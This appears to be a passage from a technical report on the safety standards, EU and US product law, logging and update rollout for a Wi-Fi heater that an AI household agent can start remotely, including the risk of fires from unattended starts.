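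UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) covers autonomous products, mainly vehicles. The maker writes a safety case, which argues that the product is acceptably safe and gives evidence for each claim. An assessor then checks that the case is complete and well supported. For the heater, one claim might be that an unattended start is safe with cloth on the grille. The evidence would include the draping tests and the trials that measure how often the agent starts the heater wrongly. UL 4600 is the best match for a cross-layer failure, but the maker still has to identify the towel as a hazard. A full safety case would also take far more than the 92 hours of analysis suggested for the heater.

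### The standards by layer

A dash means that the layer is not a main subject of the standard.

| Standard and edition | Materials | Actuators | Embedded controls | Network and cloud | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 60335-1 (2020, amended 2025), with 60335-2-30 for heaters (2009, amended to 2021) | Felt covers, hot surfaces | Constant heating | Single faults, protective software | Annex U, where it applies | – |
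| IEC 60730-1 (2022) | – | – | Control faults, software classes | Some attention to connected systems | – |
| UL 1278 (2014, revised to May 2025) | Terry cloth, flammability | Heating, stalled fan | Tip-over switch, component failure | Remote commands | – |
| ISO 13482 (2014, under revision) | Robot's shape and surfaces | Speed, force, stability | Protective stops | – | Incorrect decisions, in general terms |
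| UL 3300 (a full standard since the 2021 outline) | Fire and shock | Moving parts | Safety controls | – | – |
| ETSI EN 303 645 (2024) | – | – | Secure software | Passwords, updates, outages | – |
| EN 18031 (2024) | – | – | Secure storage and updates | Access control, network protection | – |
| CTA-2088.2 (listed by CPSC in 2021) | – | – | – | Robot cybersecurity | – |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | – | – | AI in safety functions | – | Guidance only |
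| UL 4600 (2023) | Part of the safety case | Part of the safety case | Part of the safety case | Part of the safety case | Part of the safety case |

The heater standards include a test with cloth on the grille, but they don't test the agent that controls the heater. The AI standards cover the agent, but none of them includes a test with cloth. UL 4600 can connect the two sets of standards, though it is mainly used for vehicles.

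### Why the source of a bad command may not matter

Committees that write heater standards assume that controls will fail, so they require hardware that keeps the heater safe when that happens. A thermostat can stick, a relay can weld shut, and a person can forget that the heater is on. A language model is also an unreliable control because it can send the wrong command.

This argument is particularly strong for a heater because a heater can do so little. The worst command any model can give it is to run at full power indefinitely, and the relay-bypass test already reproduces that. When a technician starts a cold heater under terry cloth and leaves it running, the result applies whether the heater would have been turned on by a stale calendar, a hostile invitation, a stolen credential or next month's model update. If the hardware is safe under every plausible covering, the maker does not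 need to know why the heater came on. The 300,000 simulated trials cover only one version of one agent.

The weak point is "every plausible covering". A laboratory that uses the full drape twice and all six partial drapes has tried eight arrangements. Suppose the cut-out misses one arrangement in ten, as in the pessimistic fire estimate. If the eight were a random sample of how people leave cloth on heaters, the heater would pass all of them with a probability of

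(1 − 0.1)⁸ ≈ 0.43.

Laboratories choose severe test arrangements, so the chance in real use is probably lower. But passing the test does not show whether a cut-out misses one case in ten or one in 1,000, and that difference changed the estimated number of fires a hundredfold.

The maker should still improve the hardware first. The tests already exist, and a committee could strengthen them by adding 30 or more varied arrangements of cloth. The argument is much weaker for hazards that don't depend on the heater overheating.

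### Harm from permitted actions

A heater may bring a small nursery to 31 °C while all its parts stay within their temperature limits. Lee's test showed that a cut-out can stay closed in a dangerously hot room. In December 2020, CPSC recorded that a task group its staff had helped set up had discussed performance requirements and labels for this hazard. The group's draft changes included a simpler cord tag. Intertek's list of changes for May 2025 includes no limit on room temperature.

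The AENO panel's instructions warn against using it in a small room with someone who cannot leave alone, and say to keep textiles and curtains at least a metre from the air outlet. The panel also carries a "Do not cover" symbol 15 mm high. These warnings are for the person who operates the heater. When an agent operates it, there may be nobody in the room to see the symbol. The provider could include the warnings in the agent's instructions, but the agent would still need to know where the heater is and what is on it.

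Harm from cold is even harder to cover. In the nursery scenario, the cut-out that left the baby cold would pass a laboratory's tests. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2020) limits Part 1 to reasonably foreseeable hazards that all persons encounter. It generally does not account for people who cannot use the appliance safely without supervision, or for children playing with it. The child who built a den on the heater is therefore, at best, at the edge of its scope.

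Two products can also create a hazard together after each has passed its own tests. For example, a household agent could close motorised curtains and start a heater, but the agent isn't part of either product. The heater part of the series doesn't cover motorised curtains, and curtain tests don't usually include a heater that an agent controls. The series develops product by product, so the ninth edition of the washing-machine part added its own requirements for remote operation, according to IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances*.

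### When stopping is dangerous

The hardware argument requires a state that is safe whatever the controller does. For heat, switching the element off nearly always provides one. A standing humanoid has no equivalent. If a 30 kg robot (an illustrative weight) loses power and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases

30 × 9.8 × 0.7 ≈ 206 joules,

about four times the energy of the 100 kg mower moving at one metre per second. A robot that keeps its balance can also do harm by stopping, as in Chen and colleagues' example of hot soup spilling onto a child.

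The robot's software therefore has to choose how the robot stops, which makes the software part of the safety function. A test that cuts the power would show how the robot falls but not whether it recognises a toddler beside it, so tests of such robots also need to cover the model's decisions.

### Changes after the certificate

TUV NORD Baltik's results apply only to the panel it tested. The 2001 edition of the appliance standard required the laboratory to repeat the software evaluation if a modification could affect the tests of protective electronic circuits. A new model in the agent provider's cloud doesn't affect those circuits, so under such a rule the heater's certificate would remain valid. That is reasonable if the hardware can handle any command. But a new model can change how often the heater starts in an empty room, which none of the heater tests measures.

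In 2021, staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission raised concerns about products that change as they adapt to data and receive updates. They proposed asking whether each new version is still safe and monitoring changes against limits fixed in advance. The Commission had not reviewed or accepted their report. One standard the report lists, UL 5500, covers remote software updates, but a heater's maker may have no update to examine when another company changes the agent that controls the heater.

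Committees cannot revise standards as fast as providers update AI models. Intertek gives makers until December 2028 to meet the UL 1278 revision of May 2025, and a provider that updates its model every month would release about 42 versions in that time. It would be more practical for a standard to fix the conditions of use. The maker of a heater could state how many unattended starts its protection allows for each winter, and the heater could count them and block further remote starts once it reaches that number. A laboratory could test this limit without access to any model.

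## Legal duties and repeating the analysis after sale

A heater's certificate can stay valid while the agent controlling the heater changes every month, so it matters who is legally required to reassess the risk. In the European Union, the heater's maker must analyse the risk before sale and keep the documents current. US federal law generally doesn't require the maker to write a hazard analysis, but the maker must report a dangerous defect quickly. Neither EU nor US law clearly requires the agent's provider to check how a new model will use another company's heater.

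### The heater under European law

The EU rule that fits the example best is *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the General Product Safety Regulation. It has applied since 13 December 2024, according to European Commission guidelines. Anyone assessing a product under it must consider learning and predictive functions, cybersecurity, the possible loss of a connection, and the risk to children, older people and people with disabilities. They must also consider "non-embedded items" meant to determine or change how the product works, which describes a household agent well. The maker must carry out an internal risk analysis before sale, and must keep the technical documents up to date and available to the authorities for ten years.

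Much of this doesn't apply to a connected heater. The regulation fills gaps left by harmonisation legislation, the EU laws that set common requirements for particular kinds of product. When such a law covers a product, Articles 9 to 18 of the regulation do not apply, including the duty to analyse risk and the rule on later modifications. The list of things to consider applies only to risks that the other law does not cover.

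The Radio Equipment Directive, one of these laws, covers most products that a household agent can command, including a heater with a Wi-Fi module. The directive requires its own risk analysis, and the maker has to take later design changes into account while production continues. But it has no comparable list that names learning functions and outside software. It covers the risk of fire from overheating but arguably not the risk to an infant when a heater stays off, so the general regulation might apply only to the second risk.

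Aonghus Heatley of the law firm Fieldfisher told Compliance Week that the general regulation clearly requires a safety assessment throughout a product's lifespan, including updates. His reading is fair for products the regulation fully covers, but the regulation covers most connected products only in part.

### When AI counts as a safety component

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. AI in a product is high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed the duties for AI in products by a year, to 2 August 2028, and narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that serves only convenience, automation or user assistance, with no bearing on safety, no longer counts as a safety component,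 but AI whose "failure or malfunctioning" would endanger health and safety still does.

The household agent is sold for convenience, but it could endanger someone by starting the heater when it shouldn't. Even so, the high-risk rules probably don't apply to it, because it is a separate service and not a component of the heater. The heater's maker can also normally assess electrical safety without an outside body. Under the 2026 amendment, an outside assessment needed only because of radio interference doesn't count towards high-risk status.

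The phrase "failure or malfunctioning", like an FMEA worksheet, can miss harm that occurs when nothing fails. In the towel fire, the agent made a reasonable decision from the calendar it had, so a provider could argue that nothing malfunctioned.

The AI Act applies to some household products. Suppose a gas boiler uses a learned model to detect a dangerous flame and shut off the gas. An outside body has to assess gas boilers, so this model would be high-risk. But if the maker sells the first boiler of that type in July 2028, it can keep selling identical ones without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the system's design. This spares makers from recertifying old products but gives them a reason to put off improvements. A new version of the flame model should probably count as a significant change, although the amendment sets no threshold.

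### Mowers and home robots

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, covers machines with moving parts. It applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions explains that a correction replaced the original date of 14 January, which many older summaries give. The regulation excludes household appliances that already fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio laws, so it doesn't apply to the heater or to a typical robot vacuum. It probably covers robot mowers, because the Commission's guidance on the older machinery law didn't treat garden machines as household appliances. It is less clear whether it covers a humanoid robot that loads the dishwasher.

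For machines it covers, the law requires the maker's risk assessment to include "self-evolving" behaviour that the maker can foresee developing after sale. If a self-evolving system based on machine learning performs a safety function, such as stopping the blades when a child is near, an outside body has to assess it. It is less clear whether a model the maker trains once and then freezes counts as self-evolving.

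The July 2026 amendment took machinery out of the main part of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. Mower makers therefore have about 18 months under the Machinery Regulation's existing clauses before the new requirements apply.

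The Machinery Regulation defines "substantial modification" narrowly. The change must be one the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and it must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. An update that makes a mower worse at detecting children would increase the risk, but it might not meet the definition, because the repair might be a better model instead of a new guard. Monthly updates planned by the manufacturer fall outside the definition because they are planned.

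### Reports and liability

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, has required makers to report some security problems since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). A maker must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product or that a severe security incident has occurred, and a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning this. Most of the act's other duties start on 11 December 2027.

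Reports about the same accident can go to different authorities. Under Article 20 of the General Product Safety Regulation, which still applies to connected heaters, the maker must notify the product safety authority when its product causes a death or serious harm to someone's health. An accident that chars a towel but injures nobody doesn't meet that test. If a hostile calendar invitation starts a heater and the fire injures someone, the heater's maker should report the accident and the agent's provider may have to report the security flaw. Each authority could then receive only part of the relevant information, as each company's engineers did during the design.

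The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, determines who pays for damage caused by a defective product. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court judging whether a product is defective considers the product's ability to learn after sale and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. A maker can also be liable for a harmful update, or for failing to supply a safety update, if the update was within its control.

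EU law treats each unit as reaching the market on its own date, so two identical heaters on the same shop shelf may fall under different liability rules. The AI Act's exemption for older products instead depends on when the first unit of a type went on sale.

| EU law | Date | Effect on the example heater |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Since 13 December 2024 | Partial: accident notices, and risks that other laws leave uncovered |
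| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Applies |
| Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Applies to new units |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | None, because it excludes household appliances like this one |
| AI Act, safety components | From 2 August 2028 | Probably none |

In June, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described plans for further changes through a "European product act" that combines reviews of the EU's rules on standards, product legislation and market surveillance. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission seeks views on strengthening EU product safety* (2025) reported that the Commission aimed to adopt the act in the third quarter of 2026. A maker should check the current text of each law before relying on the table.

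### The United States

CPSC staff noted in their 2021 report that no US statute specifically tells the agency to regulate AI, but they concluded that it has authority over consumer products with AI built in. CPSC's authority over the heater is clear, but its authority over the household agent's provider is less certain because the agent is not built into the heater.

The Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to report a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or a product that creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Under CPSC's rules, a company must report within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably supports either conclusion. If the company is unsure, it normally has up to ten working days to investigate. The duty depends on what the company knows or should know, so a heater maker that never learns why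 its heaters switched on may not realise it has something to report.

The staff report proposed four questions for products that may contain AI. Applied to the example, they give these answers:

| Question | Answer for the heater |
|---|---|
| Is AI present? | Not in the heater, only in the agent |
| What can it do? | Start and stop the heating, set a temperature and schedule both |
| How does it affect people? | It can heat fabric with nobody there, or leave a nursery too cold or too hot |
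| Is it still safe after it changes? | The heater's maker can't tell unless the provider shares the version and test results |

An inspector who examined only the heater would stop at the first question. Students and professors at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, working with the agency, suggested a broader test that treats a system as AI-capable if it has data sources, algorithms, computation and connections. The example heater has an air sensor, a thermostat program, a microcontroller and Wi-Fi, so it would qualify despite containing no AI. Nearly every Wi-Fi thermostat would qualify too, so the test is poor at detecting AI, though it is fairly good at identifying products that an outside agent could control.

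The agency's latest AI strategy, dated 25 August 2026, doesn't take these questions further. In it, CPSC staff describe the agency's own use of AI, for example to analyse injury data, screen imports and help compliance officers assess samples. Faster analysis might reveal a cluster of heater fires sooner, but only if the injury records show that an agent started the heaters. The strategy also requires procedures for rolling back or suspending the agency's high-impact AI systems when they fail. A heater maker would benefit from the same procedures for the agents that command its products.

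### The United Kingdom and China

In Great Britain, the General Product Safety Regulations 2005 still contain the basic duty to sell only safe products. A separate law, in force since April 2024, bans universal default passwords on connected products and requires makers to state how long they will supply security updates. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers write new product rules that cover software. Lewis Silkin reported in November 2025 that the government had promised a new framework for product safety and online marketplaces, and that the Law Commission was conducting a review. In China, room heaters need compulsory certification before sale, but the certificate covers only the heater, not the agent controlling it. The recall rules for consumer products there, in force since 2020, require a maker to investigate a suspected defect and report it to the market regulator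 if it is dangerous. A bad combination of heater and agent can therefore lead to a recall.

### An update from another company

Suppose the agent's provider releases a new model that turns on the example heater an hour before a calendar appointment instead of half an hour before. Owners like arriving in a warm room, and the provider's tests find no errors. The update doubles the time the heater runs in an empty study, but the heater's own software doesn't change.

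Under the General Product Safety Regulation, a company that substantially modifies another company's product, physically or digitally, takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected part, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall safety. A modification is substantial only if it increases the risk or alters the hazard and the original risk assessment did not foresee the change. Changes that consumers make for their own use, or that someone makes on their behalf, don't count.

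The provider has three good arguments that this rule does not make it responsible. It changed its own software, not the heater. The owner chose to connect the two, so the provider may have acted on the owner's behalf. And if the heater's maker assessed the risks properly, it foresaw that agents would change the heating times. The more carefully the maker considered agents, the weaker the case that the provider has become responsible. This is also one of the articles that do not apply to a heater covered by the radio law.

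The AI Act as amended in 2026 has better rules for sharing information. When another company turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must give that company technical documents, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers of high-risk systems must also have written agreements with the companies that supply their models and tools. The household agent is probably not high-risk, in which case the heater's maker has no right to any of this.

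If a fire follows, the injured person could sue both companies under the Product Liability Directive. The claim against the heater's maker would be that a heater sold for remote control should be safe when an agent starts it early. The provider could be liable if the court finds its software defective. A "works with" logo on the box probably wouldn't make the heater's maker responsible for the agent itself, because recommending a brand doesn't count as consent to its software, according to the directive's preamble.

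The heater's maker should reassess the heater, since only the maker knows how the cut-out responds to cloth. The provider should assess its own change and tell the maker about it. However, the law is better at compensating people after this fire than at making anyone repeat the analysis beforehand, and no law discussed here clearly requires the provider to tell the maker about the change.

A contract can fill the gap. Besides the version identifier on every command, the maker could ask the agent's provider for 30 days' notice of any change to when or why the agent starts heating, a list of known failures and a test account. A provider that works with thousands of device makers may reasonably refuse to negotiate with each one or hold back a security fix for 30 days, but it could publish the same notice to everyone and exempt urgent fixes. A small maker without such an agreement has to rely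 on limits in the heater, such as a maximum unattended running time, and assume that the agent will run the heater for that long.

### Which changes reopen the analysis

Repeating the full 92 hours of analysis for every monthly update would take about 1,100 hours a year, more than half of one engineer's working time. Most updates affect only part of the analysis.

| Change | What the maker should repeat |
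|---|---|
| New model version with the same functions | Simulated trials and the estimated rate of wrong starts |
| Agent can start heating for a new reason or use new data | The STPA control structure, unsafe control actions and scenarios |
| New heater firmware | Tests of the run-time limit and permitted commands |
| New relay, cut-out or casing | The FMEA rows for that part and the tests with cloth |
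| Owners start using the heater in nurseries | The hazards, the warnings and the limits on remote control |
| A fire, burn or near miss | Every entry that includes one of its conditions |

The maker will miss many of these changes if it waits for announcements. The earlier start time would first appear in the logs, with more heaters coming on an hour before anyone touched them. A person should review those patterns each month, along with complaints and returned heaters.

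### What to log

For each start, the maker's server should record the time, the target temperature, the agent's version, the stated reason for heating, when someone last touched the heater's buttons, and when the heater confirmed that it had stopped. A fire could destroy records kept only on the heater. The agent's provider needs to keep the calendar entry or message that led to the command, because the heater's maker never receives it. A shared command number would let an investigator match the two records.

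At a forum that CPSC staff held in 2021, panellists warned that a product that has changed over time is hard to evaluate after an incident. Investigators would face that problem if the product's log didn't include version numbers. For products it fully covers, the General Product Safety Regulation requires companies to be able to identify for six years who supplied any embedded software. The agent isn't embedded, so the maker should voluntarily keep the same record of who supplied it.

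These logs also show when a home is empty, so the maker should restrict access to them and delete the detailed records after a fixed period, perhaps two winters, unless they concern an incident.

### Releasing an update in stages

A staged release sends the update to a small share of homes, then to more if nothing goes wrong. One percent of the 500,000 heaters in the fire estimate, at two starts a day each, would make 70,000 starts in a winter week. If the rate of wrong starts with nobody there is still 1 in 100,000, the maker should expect 0.7 of them that week, or seven if the update has raised that rate tenfold.

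A simple rule is to halt the release at the third wrong start. If wrong starts occur independently, this rule would stop a harmless update about 3 percent of the time and miss the tenfold increase about 3 percent of the time. Fires would be too rare to use as the trigger, because seven wrong starts would cause only 0.014 fires on average in the pessimistic case. If all 500,000 heaters got the bad update at once, there would be about 700 wrong starts and 1.4 fires a week.

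The heater can't detect whether anyone was there, so the maker has to find out another way. It could pay some owners to have a motion sensor beside the heater and choose those homes for the first stage. That stage should end after a set number of heater starts rather than a set number of days, since a week in July would produce almost no evidence.

The agent's provider controls the release of its own model. If commands carry a version identifier, the heater maker's server can still limit remote starts from the new version to 1 percent of homes. The other owners would have to use the maker's app for a while, and some would complain.

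### Rollback and recall by software

The maker can roll back the heater's firmware to an earlier version, but it has to block versions with known security flaws, or an attacker could reinstall one. It can't restore an old agent model that the provider has retired. Instead, it can have the heater refuse remote starts from the new agent while leaving the app and the heater's own buttons working.

A maker can also correct a dangerous product through a software update, without owners having to return it, as Nest did with its smoke alarms. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, a "recall" is a measure aimed at getting the product returned, so such an update would count as another kind of corrective measure. The maker still has to tell owners, and often the authorities, what was wrong.

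Suppose an update makes the heater off-only, and 100,000 of the 500,000 heaters are offline when the maker releases it. Most of those can't receive remote commands either, so they are safe from this hazard until they reconnect. The exceptions are heaters that take the agent's commands through a hub in the house but never contact the maker's server. The maker needs to find the owners of these heaters by other means, such as sales records.

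Software can't move a badly placed cut-out, so that defect needs a physical repair or a refund. Blocking remote starts would reduce the number of unattended fires, but a person could still switch the heater on by hand and leave the room.

The correction can itself leave a nursery without heat if it takes effect on a winter night. Unless the heaters are an immediate fire risk, the maker should warn owners first, apply the update during the day and require someone in each home to confirm that they have seen the warning.
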